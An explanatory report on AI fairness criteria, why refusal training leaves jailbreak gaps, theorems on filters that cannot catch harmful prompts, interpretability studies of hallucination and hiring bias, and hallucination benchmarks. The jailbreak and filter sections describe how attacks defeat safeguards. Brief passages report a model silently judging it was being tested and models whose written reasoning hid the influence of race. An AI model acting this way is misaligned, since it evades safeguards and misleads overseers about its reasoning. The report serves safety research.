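Another reply is that one of the criteria is a poor one. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) rejects the demand that truly similar people in different groups have the same distribution of scores. It argues instead for calibration and an equal ability in each group to tell positive cases from negative ones. These two goals are compatible.

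So when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, every system will fail some fairness criterion. That does not make any particular prejudice unavoidable. For example, a program can pass a paired audit even though its false-positive rates differ between groups. The theorem also takes the base rates as given, although they may themselves reflect bias. If "reoffending" means a new arrest and police arrest one group more readily, the recorded rates will differ by more than the behaviour does. Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept. Choosing between the criteria means deciding which errors do the most harm.

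It is often unclear what fairness criteria would measure in a chatbot. A model that drafts emails, for example, has no false-positive rate until someone specifies a task, a population and a right answer. Anthis and colleagues argue that a general-purpose model cannot be fair across all its uses, because each use and population calls for different standards. Their argument is about feasibility and is not a formal proof. They recommend testing models in specific settings.

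### Why refusal training leaves gaps

The standard explanation of jailbreaks comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposed two causes after studying GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, leading models at the time.

One cause of jailbreaks is competing objectives. The goals of predicting text, following instructions and refusing harmful requests usually agree, but a user can write a request where refusing conflicts with behavior that the rest of the training strongly rewards.

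The other is mismatched generalisation. Refusal training uses far less varied data than pre-training does, so it doesn't cover all of a model's abilities. The model may answer a harmful request that relies on an ability outside that coverage, because it has learned how to respond to that kind of input but not when to refuse.

Wei and colleagues used these ideas to design attacks. For each of 32 harmful requests, at least one of the 28 attacks they tried succeeded against each model. Because the companies keep their training methods private, their success supports the two explanations only indirectly. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports new experimental support for the second explanation.

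Wei and colleagues also argued that larger models would not solve the problem, because more data and computing power do not resolve a conflict between training goals, and a more capable model has more abilities for refusal training to cover. In their tests, some elaborate attacks worked on GPT-4 but failed on the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo, which could not understand them. Other attacks worked better on the smaller model, so the tests are weak evidence that jailbreaking gets easier overall as models improve. A model that understands more may also recognise more harmful requests, and theory alone does not show which effect is larger.

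"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" recommends "safety-capability parity", which means safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A simple classifier will miss a harmful exchange that it can't interpret.

### Behaviours that training makes rare

Refusal training can make a harmful answer very unlikely without making it impossible. Wolf and colleagues asked whether a user could bring the behaviour back with the right text. They describe the finished assistant, P, as a mixture of an ill-behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved component P₊:

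P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here α is the weight of the ill-behaved component before the user types anything. Post-training is meant to make α tiny, but the weights change during the conversation. Text that is much more typical of one component raises that component's weight, just as a run of wrong notes makes a listener more confident that the pianist is a beginner.

Wolf and colleagues give every sentence a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). They assume that the ill-behaved component's average score is at most γ, a negative number, whatever text came before. They then prove that there is a text that brings the average score of the assistant's next sentence below γ + ε, and that its length in sentences is about

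(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

The number β measures how easy the two components are to tell apart, and ε is how close to γ one wants to get. The weight α appears only inside a logarithm, so making the behaviour rarer by reducing α helps very little. With β = 5 and ε = 0.1, the attacker must write about 3.5 sentences if α is one in a million, and about 4.9 if it is one in a billion.

The result depends heavily on assuming that the ill-behaved component stays bad and distinct from the other component, however long the text becomes. Suppose instead that a model has at least a 90% chance of returning to good behaviour after each bad sentence. The probability of n bad sentences in a row is then at most 0.1ⁿ, which drops below any fixed α once n is large enough. The theorem doesn't apply to such a model, because it has no component that keeps producing bad sentences. Whether developers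 can train models to recover this reliably is an empirical question.

Wolf and colleagues tested their theory on Llama 2 13B, an open model from 2023, and found that a few sentences could reverse its behaviour on two traits, agreeableness and attitudes to immigration. They could not extract the model's true components, so they used a separately trained model as a stand-in for the bad component. They estimated that β was about five times larger in the assistant than in the base model, and conjecture that post-training may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out.

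This theorem applies only to the model, not to a classifier that reads the user's text and blocks it. Text that is highly typical of bad behaviour might be easy for such a classifier to spot.

### Filters that do less work than the model

A classifier has to use little compute, or it would add too much to the cost of every answer. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that this limit can prevent it from detecting harmful prompts. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model, and a source of prompts that make it produce harmful output, such that no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell the two sources apart.

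The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that someone can set quickly but nobody can solve without a fixed amount of step-by-step computation. The model has time to do this computation and the filter does not, so the model can respond to something the filter can't detect. This is a formal counterpart of Wei and colleagues' point about parity.

A second theorem concerns filters that screen outputs. For every model, there are a second model with a similar running time and a standard of harm such that the second model's outputs are harmful by that standard, but no efficient filter can tell them from the first model's. This holds even for filters that use more computation than the model. However, the filter has no access to the standard of harm, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. *Extending the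 Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) restates the proof and makes clear that it depends on this standard, because the construction replaces the standard as well as the model. The theorem therefore has little bearing on a filter that looks for something recognisable, such as instructions for making a particular explosive.

Both theorems show that some model would defeat every filter of the given kind, which is much weaker than showing that any commercial model does. Ball and colleagues accept that the model in their first proof may be contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real ones. Their example is a flaw in Ethereum contracts that seemed artificial until thieves used it in 2016 to take more than $60 million.

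The theorems also cover only filters without access to the model's internal states while it runs. They therefore don't apply to the detectors proposed in *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), which read those states. A company can use such detectors to guard its own model, but a customer with only chat access cannot.

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, combine the two lines of theory. They assume that post-training makes harmful outputs rarer but never reduces the probability of any of them to zero, and that a filter then picks one answer from a limited number of candidates. Some chance of harm remains because every candidate might be harmful, although a filter that can refuse to answer avoids this problem. Even without refusals, the chance could be tiny. If each of 16 candidates had an independent 42% chance of being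 harmful and the filter recognised harm perfectly, it would have to pick a harmful answer about once in a million tries.

Their experiments found far more harm than that. With one type of filter, the share of harmful answers from a small Llama model fell from 42% with one candidate to 28% with 16 and 26% with 64. For the largest model in the comparison, it fell from 24% to 12% and then 9%. Dutt and colleagues describe these curves as levelling off above zero, although the largest model's curve was still falling. They used keywords both to choose the answers and to judge whether those answers were harmful, so the remaining harm probably reflects crude filters more than a theoretical limit.

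*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves another impossibility result. It applies to defences that preserve the model's usefulness and alter user inputs continuously, so that similar inputs stay similar. The result doesn't cover trained refusals, human review or filters that block some inputs outright, and the paper warns against reading it as proof that defence is futile.

None of these results shows how hard it is to find an input that works. Even Wolf and colleagues' formula gives only the input's length, and a five-sentence text can be very hard to find among all possible five-sentence texts. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) argues that a weakness matters in practice only if someone can exploit it at a cost that its value justifies. The evidence on that cost comes from expert attacks, covered later.

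Some theorems also guarantee some resistance to jailbreaks. The first such guarantee, for a defence called SmoothLLM, assumed that an attack always stops working once a certain number of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) assumes only that the attack usually stops working. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, give a guarantee that covers every variant of an input within a set number of changes. In their tests on Llama 3, the method cut the success rate of one family of automated attacks from 84.2% to 1.2% and kept 94.1% of the model's usefulness on harmless requests. The guarantee doesn't cover a user who rewrites the whole request, because that exceeds the set number of changes.

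## What happens inside the model

The proofs describe a model only by its outputs. Researchers can also examine the calculations behind an output, and change them to see whether the output changes. This work explains some hallucinations in fair detail. It explains less about bias and jailbreaks, and most of it concerns small or older models.

### Reading and changing a model's activity

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, every word or piece of a word has its own long list of numbers, called activations. A single number rarely corresponds to anything a person could name, but certain combinations of numbers often track a concept. Researchers call such a combination a direction, because the list can be pictured as a point in space that moves one way as the concept strengthens and the opposite way as it weakens.

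The simplest way to find a direction, such as one for gender, is to run the model on many texts about men and on matching texts about women, average the activations for each set, and subtract one average from the other. Another way is to train a sparse autoencoder, a separate program that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few entries, called features, from a large dictionary. Nobody tells the program which concepts to look for, so researchers label each feature afterwards by looking at the texts that activate it.

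A feature that is active whenever a model makes something up might still be a by-product of the error. To test for cause, researchers change the activations while the model is running. If x is the list of numbers and d is the direction, they replace x with

x + αd

where a positive α strengthens the concept and a negative α suppresses it. If the output changes as predicted, and random directions don't have the same effect, the direction helps to produce that output. This is weaker evidence about ordinary use when α has to be very large.

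### Familiar and unfamiliar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to study Google's small Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then looked for features that were active for one group and inactive for the other.

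They found some features that worked for all four kinds of name. In the smallest model, one feature was active on the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another on the non-existent "Turquoise Submarine". The unknown-name features were also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training text ended.

The researchers then asked the assistant version of the smallest model 100 questions about unknown names. It declined some of them. It declined almost all of them when they strengthened the unknown-name feature, and far fewer when they blocked it. In one example, the model declined a question about a made-up player, Wilson Brown, but invented an answer once they strengthened the known-name feature. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma 2 model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The interventions were also drastic, adding numbers about twice the size of the activations.

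Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base model, yet the same features controlled how the assistant behaved. So the base model probably already distinguished familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and post-training connected that distinction to declining to answer.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. When they gave the model the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" as plain text to continue, it wrote "Pickleball". When a user asked the same thing in a chat, it apologised and said it had no record of him.

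The researchers traced this apology to a group of "can't answer" features, which seem to be active by default whenever a user addresses the assistant. A familiar name such as "Michael Jordan" activates features for known names and known answers, which suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "Basketball". "Michael Batkin" does not activate these known-name and known-answer features, so the "can't answer" features stay active. When the researchers strengthened the known-answer features in the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess.

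### How a half-known name leads to an invented answer

A model can recognise a person's name but lack the information to answer a question about them. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write.

Karpathy's name was familiar enough to activate several of the known-name and known-answer features, though more weakly than Jordan's had, and those features held back the "can't answer" response. The model then had to produce a title, and because it associated Karpathy with deep learning, a famous title from that field was a plausible guess. When the researchers suppressed the known-name and known-answer features strongly enough, the "can't answer" features recovered and the model declined. Without any intervention, it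 also declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, whose name it didn't recognise.

This fills a gap in the statistical account of hallucination, which explains why a base model has to guess at missing facts but not why an assistant that has learned to decline still guesses. If the mechanism is general, invented answers should be most common when a question concerns people or topics that appear often in a model's training data but asks for a detail the model never learned. The mechanism doesn't settle whether such errors grow with capability, because a more capable model recognises more names but has also learned more facts about each of them.

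Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism, even in Haiku. Strengthening the features for unfamiliar names did not make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan, and most of the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity.

### Signals of uncertainty

A more useful signal would track whether the model knows the particular answer. Ferrando and colleagues looked for one in Gemma 2B, another small assistant model. They excluded questions it declined to answer and compared its activations just before right and wrong answers. The feature that best separated the two was also active on news reports about undisclosed facts, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation.

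In pairs of one right and one wrong answer, this feature is more active before the wrong answer about 73% of the time, where chance would give 50%. So the model's internal state carries some information about whether its answer will be wrong before it writes the first word, yet it still answers. But a developer who made the model decline to answer whenever this feature was active would also lose many correct answers.

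Asking the model directly what it knows is not much help. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a name, it favoured "yes" even for names it did not know.

Newer models' answers contain usable information about their uncertainty. This is why errors fell when Kalai and colleagues tried having models answer twice in 2026, a remedy that doesn't require access to activations.

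There is also evidence that newer models' activations contain judgements that don't appear in their output. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe activations in ordinary words and a second copy to rebuild the activations from the description. Anthropic used this method to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model judged that it was being tested but didn't say so. These judgements are about the model's situation, though, and a model could make them while having a poor sense of which facts it knows.

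### Race and gender in hiring decisions

Researchers can use the same methods to check whether a model relies on race or gender even when told not to. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, did this with a paired audit of hiring decisions. They took 111 real information technology résumés and changed the names to signal that the candidate was Black or white, and male or female. The model then decided whether to offer each candidate an interview.

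The experiments covered three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and four open ones (Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B and two sizes of Gemma-3). Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short legal reminder to a detailed statement of fairness principles. The main results are averages over the four instructions.

Given only a résumé and an instruction, the models showed little bias. In the open models, the interview rates of Black and white candidates differed by no more than about 2 percentage points. Karvonen and Marks then added realistic details, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from Meta's public careers page. The gap rose from 2 to 11 points for Mistral and reached 6 to 9 points for the three commercial models. The largest average gap in any setting was 12 points, and with particular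 instructions the gap was as high as 15.

The gaps always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, though the gender gaps were generally smaller. This is still bias, because the résumés were otherwise identical. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity was responsible, but deleting it left the gaps in the commercial models about the same size. Descriptions of General Motors and Palantir produced gaps in the same direction, and the study doesn't explain why.

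When the commercial models had to reason in writing before deciding, the gap disappeared. It came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no mention of race or gender with either method.

They also examined Claude 4 Sonnet with its built-in reasoning mode, in a setting where it selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 points more often. For 63 résumés, changing the name changed the decision, but this influence never appeared in its reasoning. A manager reading one of these explanations would see an ordinary assessment of qualifications, and could detect the bias only by comparing matched candidates.

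Karvonen and Marks tested whether internal representations of race and gender were causing the gaps by changing those representations in the four open models. They first found a direction for each trait by comparing activations between groups on short machine-written scenarios about decisions such as hiring and lending. Then, while the model read a résumé, they moved its activations to the midpoint between the two groups on each direction. For example, if texts about Black people average 4 on the race direction and texts about white people average −2, every candidate's value is set to 1. This cut the gaps to less than 1 point in most settings and less than 2.5 points in all of them.

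The edit did little other damage. On MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, Mistral and Gemma-2 lost less than half a point. The larger Gemma-3 model lost 1.1 points and the smaller one lost 3.7.

Removing names from the résumés did not remove the bias. When Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymised résumés, the open models favoured graduates of Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over graduates of Georgetown and Emory. This alone is weak evidence of racial bias, because the colleges differ in more than race. But the same edit removed most of the gap, which suggests that the models had inferred race from the college.

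Karvonen and Marks checked the written reasoning only in commercial models and changed the activations only in open ones, so they did not follow the whole process in any single model. Their prompts usually lacked a detailed job description, which real screening would include.

Newer models also represent such traits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues obtained descriptions from Claude models that mention a user's gender or occupation when the context reveals it, although a model can represent a trait without using it in a decision. Written reasoning may also become a worse guide to what happens inside the model. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

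### Refusals and the reach of training

Refusal of harmful requests also appears to have a narrow internal basis. Ferrando and colleagues cite earlier work that traced it to a single direction, but Lindsey and colleagues found a more complicated mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

In Haiku, one set of features responds to particular dangers, such as hacking, mostly in ordinary prose. These features activate a second set, which responds to harmful requests in general, mostly in chats, and leads to a refusal. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learns about the separate dangers in pre-training and that post-training connects them to refusal. Haiku will write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach or with ammonia, but it refuses to write one for using them together, because the mixture gives off a toxic gas. If the model failed to connect the mixture with the danger, it would treat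 the request as harmless. Such failures could be one source of the mismatched generalisation that Wei and colleagues described.

Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, writes more broadly in the December 2026 update that alignment training (training to make a model behave as its developers intend) "often generalizes poorly". According to Lindsey, efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a judgement by people with unusual access to the models, and Lindsey gives no failure rate.

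Other research from Anthropic's fellowship programme is more encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Yueh-Han, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training to reduce ten failures, including compliance with jailbreaks. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not trained against and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But public benchmarks already measured all ten failures, and a developer can't train this way against a failure nobody has noticed.

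### One origin, different mechanisms

These explanations cover only a small part of what models do. Lindsey and colleagues say their tracing method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they published the successes. They also apply the method to a simplified replacement for the model, so they have to check the results on the real one.

Two leading teams have since moved away from trying to explain models completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team would concentrate on practical problems, and Lindsey describes a similar change at Anthropic.

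On this evidence, the three failures all originate in training but have different mechanisms. During pre-training, a model learns which names are familiar, forms associations with race and gender, and acquires knowledge of harmful subjects. Post-training only partly controls how the model uses what it has learned. Hallucination and jailbreaks are the most alike, because in both cases the model has learned to decline but something prevents it from doing so. Even so, Haiku's "can't answer" features respond to missing knowledge, while its "harmful request" features respond to danger. In the hiring bias, information about race and gender affected an ordinary yes-or-no decision, so there was no failure to decline. Fixing one of these mechanisms may therefore leave the other two failures unchanged.

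## Hallucination tests across models

Hallucination has not risen or fallen steadily as models have improved. More capable models answer more factual questions correctly, which leaves fewer to get wrong. But how often they guess at the rest varies from one release to the next, and during 2026 it rose at some companies and fell at others.

### How AA-Omniscience works

Much of this evidence comes from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall that the independent testing company Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics.

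An AI agent wrote the questions from official documentation and other authoritative publications, then revised or discarded the ambiguous ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the agent narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The questions are meant to be answerable only by an expert, and Jackson and colleagues tested them on models from many companies to make sure the final set was hard enough.

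The model gets no web search, documents or other tools. Its instructions are to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. A second model grades the answer. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. An answer of 24.8 counts as correct, 25 as partially correct, 28.0 as incorrect, and "I'm not certain" as not attempted.

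A correct answer scores +1, an incorrect one −1, and an abstention or a partially correct answer 0. If a model gets c answers right and i wrong out of n questions, then

net score = 100 × (c − i)/n

hallucination rate = i/(n − c)

Under Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule, a one-point penalty for a wrong answer corresponds to a confidence target of 50%. The instructions seem to set a higher target, and they don't include the penalty.

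The grading is stricter than Kim and colleagues would want. A response counts as "not attempted" only if it gives no answer, so a wrong answer with a warning to check it would probably count as a hallucination.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the question set with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed the questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, added new ones, and corrected others. Most models score lower on the new set, and scores on the two versions are not comparable.

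### Counting wrong answers

The hallucination rate leaves out the questions a model answers correctly. This makes it a measure of how a model behaves when it doesn't know something, and a poor guide to how many false answers it gives. For that, one has to multiply:

wrong answers as a share of all questions = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which led Artificial Analysis's overall ranking in September, is a good example. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured its accuracy at 67.2%, then a record, and its hallucination rate at 72.6%. The table compares it with a hypothetical model that has 40% accuracy and a 50% hallucination rate, and with Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from 2025 that Jackson and colleagues tested.

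| Per 1,000 questions | Fable 5.1 | Imaginary model | Claude 4.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 672 | 400 | 160 |
| Not correct | 328 | 600 | 840 |
| Hallucination rate | 72.6% | 50% | 26% |
| Wrong answers | 238 | 300 | 218 |

Fable 5.1 has a higher hallucination rate than the imaginary model but gives fewer wrong answers. Its rate is almost three times Haiku's, but it gives about the same number of wrong answers as Haiku and four times as many right ones.

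Someone reading an answer is concerned instead with how likely it is to be false. Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions, so about a quarter of its answers were wrong. Haiku has the lowest hallucination rate of the three, but its answers to these questions were the most likely to be false, with more wrong than right.

The rates also cover different sets of questions. Fable 5.1's rate covers the third of the test that it couldn't answer, while Haiku's covers most of the test. This may put a well-informed model at a disadvantage, because more of the questions it can't answer are probably about people and subjects it half knows. Lindsey and colleagues found that a half-known name led Claude 3.5 Haiku to invent an answer.

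Current results show the same tension between high accuracy and a low hallucination rate. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. It is therefore wrong on about 12% of all questions, which makes its hallucination rate about 57%. (Anthropic's safety system passes some requests to other Claude models, so a few of these answers may not be Fable's.) Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, called Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%.

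Each Gemini model has a rate of 4%, so it must be wrong on fewer than 4% of all questions. But three settings of Fable 5.2 take the top three places, with net scores of 67, 65 and 64, so neither Gemini model can have scored above 64 or answered more than about 66% of the questions correctly.

Which is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If each wrong answer lost three points instead of one, Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 3 × 12 = 43. A model with Gemini 4's hallucination rate and only 50% accuracy would be wrong on 2% of questions and score 50 − 3 × 2 = 44. A doctor checking a dose might reasonably prefer the second model, but Fable would be preferable where wrong answers do little harm, as in a pub quiz.

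LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%. Judging by its name, it has about 1.7 billion weights, which is tiny by current standards. So even a weak model can avoid false answers on this test if it declines to answer often enough.

### Successive releases

When AA-Omniscience launched, the best net score was 4.8, for Claude 4.1 Opus, and only three of the 36 models scored above zero. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that abstained every time would have come fourth. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81%. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) announcement noted that Anthropic's models had the three lowest hallucination rates.

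Google's Gemini 3 Pro came out in the same month and took first place because it knew more. But it was no more cautious than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its hallucination rate was the same, at 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

Four later comparisons, each between an older and a newer model from the same company, differ on whether hallucination grows. All four predate version 1.1.

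| Older and newer model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56%, 55% | 88%, about 49% | about 40%, about 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5 | up 7 points | 36%, 50% | up |
| Claude Fable 5, Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.4%, 67.2% | 63.6%, 72.6% | 22.0%, 23.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra | up 4 points | 92%, 51% | down by about half |

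The Gemini comparison is the clearest evidence that a model's tendency to guess is separate from its knowledge. The accuracy and net scores for the original questions on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard imply that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave almost 50% fewer wrong answers than Gemini 3 Pro, with nearly the same accuracy, because it left many more questions unanswered.

Anthropic's models showed the opposite trend. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Opus 5 answered more questions correctly than Opus 4.8 but also guessed more often when it was uncertain. The additional correct answers did not offset the extra guessing, because at these rates total wrong answers could have fallen only if Opus 4.8 had already answered more than 75% of the questions correctly, and no model had reached 68% by September.

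Fable 5.1 shows the same thing on a smaller scale. Its extra knowledge reduced the number of questions it couldn't answer by about 5%, but its hallucination rate rose by about 14%, so it gave slightly more wrong answers than Fable 5. It also gave more right answers, which cancelled out the extra wrong ones in the net score. Fable 5.1 is therefore a step backwards if a false answer does more harm than a right answer does good.

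OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved on both measures. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) contrasts it with models that lost accuracy by becoming more cautious.

All four newer models were more capable overall, so capability alone can't explain why two of them guessed less and two guessed more. The companies' post-training choices are a likelier explanation. Instructions alone can also change how much a model guesses, as they did with GPT-5-mini in Kalai and colleagues' experiment.

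Knowledge, by contrast, increases with model size. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports a strong relationship between accuracy and size among models with downloadable weights, but a weaker one between net score and size. In 2025, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had a better net score than larger versions of the Chinese model Kimi K2 because it guessed less.

### Why people came to think that hallucination grows

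Two earlier findings did much to spread the idea that better models hallucinate more. One came from Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024). Their *Nature* paper, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, compared models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, up to GPT-4, on tasks such as addition, anagrams, geography and science questions. They classified each reply as correct, incorrect or avoidant.

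The larger and more heavily trained models gave more correct answers. They also avoided far fewer questions, and they gave plausible but wrong answers to many that earlier models had avoided. People asked to check the answers often accepted the wrong ones. The models began to answer hard questions correctly before they were fully reliable on easy ones, so users couldn't find a level of difficulty at which it was safe to stop checking.

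The "avoidant" category, though, included off-topic replies, which base models often give, as well as admissions of ignorance. Some of the drop in avoidance was therefore a side effect of making the models usable.

OpenAI reported in its April 2025 safety documentation for the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini that both hallucinated more than the older o1 on PersonQA, a set of questions on public facts about people.

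| Model | Correct | Hallucinated | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |

The last column shows the share of questions left unanswered, assuming both of OpenAI's figures are shares of all questions. On that reading, o3 answered almost all the questions that o1 had left unanswered, and got more of them wrong than right. OpenAI similarly explained that o3 makes more claims overall, so it makes more accurate claims and more inaccurate ones. The company expected the smaller o4-mini to do worse because it knows less. So both models guessed more than o1, but only o3 was better informed.

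Hallucination rates did not rise or fall steadily across newer OpenAI models. On AA-Omniscience, the rate rose from 81% for GPT-5 to 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Someone comparing only two successive models would conclude either that the problem was growing, as it appeared in the summer of 2026, or that OpenAI was solving it.

Both older findings were correct about the models of their time, but they don't show that a more capable model has to guess more. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra are counterexamples.

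### Long answers and conversations

AA-Omniscience consists of single questions answered with a name, a number or a date, but much real work involves longer exchanges. *HalluHard* (2026) tests conversations that begin with 950 questions about legal cases, medical guidelines, research and programming, and continue with follow-up questions. The model must cite a source for its factual claims. An automated judge then looks for each source on the web, opens it, even if it is a PDF, and checks whether it supports the claim.

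A model can fail this test by citing a source that doesn't exist or by citing a real source for something it doesn't contain. The second error is harder to catch because a reader who only clicks the link will find a real document.

Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the best result in the paper, hallucinating about 30% of the time, compared with about 60% without search. Even with search, claims that the cited source did not support remained common. These rates are for claims in answers to deliberately difficult questions, so they can't be compared with AA-Omniscience rates. Several stronger models have since replaced Opus 4.5.

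More capable models generally did better on HalluHard, as one would expect if they know more and read sources more carefully. But conversation makes errors harder to avoid, because an early mistake stays in the text that the model reads before each later reply, and the model may build on it. For example, if it invents a court ruling in its first answer and the user asks what the dissenting judge thought, it would naturally go on to invent a dissent.

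Length also matters, because a model that makes fewer errors per claim can still produce more documents with errors if those documents are longer. Suppose a model writes a memo with 50 factual claims, each with an independent 1% chance of being false. The chance of at least one falsehood is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. If a better model makes half as many errors per claim, and its user therefore trusts it with a memo four times as long, that chance rises to about 63%.

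Artificial Analysis's version of a test by the legal AI company Harvey gives an agent the documents for a legal matter and asks for memos, deposition summaries and similar products. Since version 1.1, any task with a serious hallucination scores zero, however good the rest is. One AI judge lists possible false statements, another tries to dismiss them, and only those it can't dismiss count. Harvey had found that legal experts choosing between two otherwise thorough documents cared a great deal about hallucinations. The check covers only statements about the matter and its documents, not citations of case law, so it would miss an invented precedent.

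### What tests without tools miss

AA-Omniscience doesn't measure how often a chatbot with web search would give its user the wrong heating value for coal coke, because such a chatbot can look the figure up. It also doesn't measure how faithfully a model summarises a document, because the model isn't given one.

Its designers argue that memory still matters when a model can search, because the model has to choose what to look for. In their example, a question mentions MCP, which clearly means the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software. A model without this knowledge might search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead. Willingness to admit ignorance also matters, because a model that is confident in its own answer has no reason to search. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a model like Claude 4.5 Haiku, which has little knowledge but often recognises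 when it lacks an answer, could work well with search.

The test's questions are much harder than most of what people ask, and Artificial Analysis keeps removing the easy ones, so errors are probably more common than in ordinary use. But Artificial Analysis also tells the model to abstain when unsure, which ordinary users rarely do, and this probably makes errors less common.

In October 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact published *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a test closer to ordinary use. The charity's staff asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested matters such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Fact-checkers judged the answers by hand for accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

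Many of the answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the main piece of misinformation associated with the more sensitive questions. The chatbots made mundane errors, such as presenting old figures or policies as current. Several described rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations, which could mislead people about what they are entitled to. A few answers changed from one day to the next, and one chatbot gave up on a question it had previously answered coherently.

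Full Fact's test has only 22 questions, all about British public life, so it can't be used to estimate a general error rate. Its strength is that it repeats the questions, which can reveal a chatbot whose answers are correct one day but wrong the next, an inconsistency that a benchmark using each question only once would miss.

Kelly and colleagues (2026), a team at Google, measured this inconsistency on a larger scale in *Humanity's First Exam*. They tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, which they built from questions that some model had already got wrong. On a single try, the five best models answered between 96% and 98% correctly. The same five averaged 86% when a model had to be right every time, on repeated tries and on close variants of the question. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that the best model reached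 92.4% on this stricter measure and was not one of Google's.

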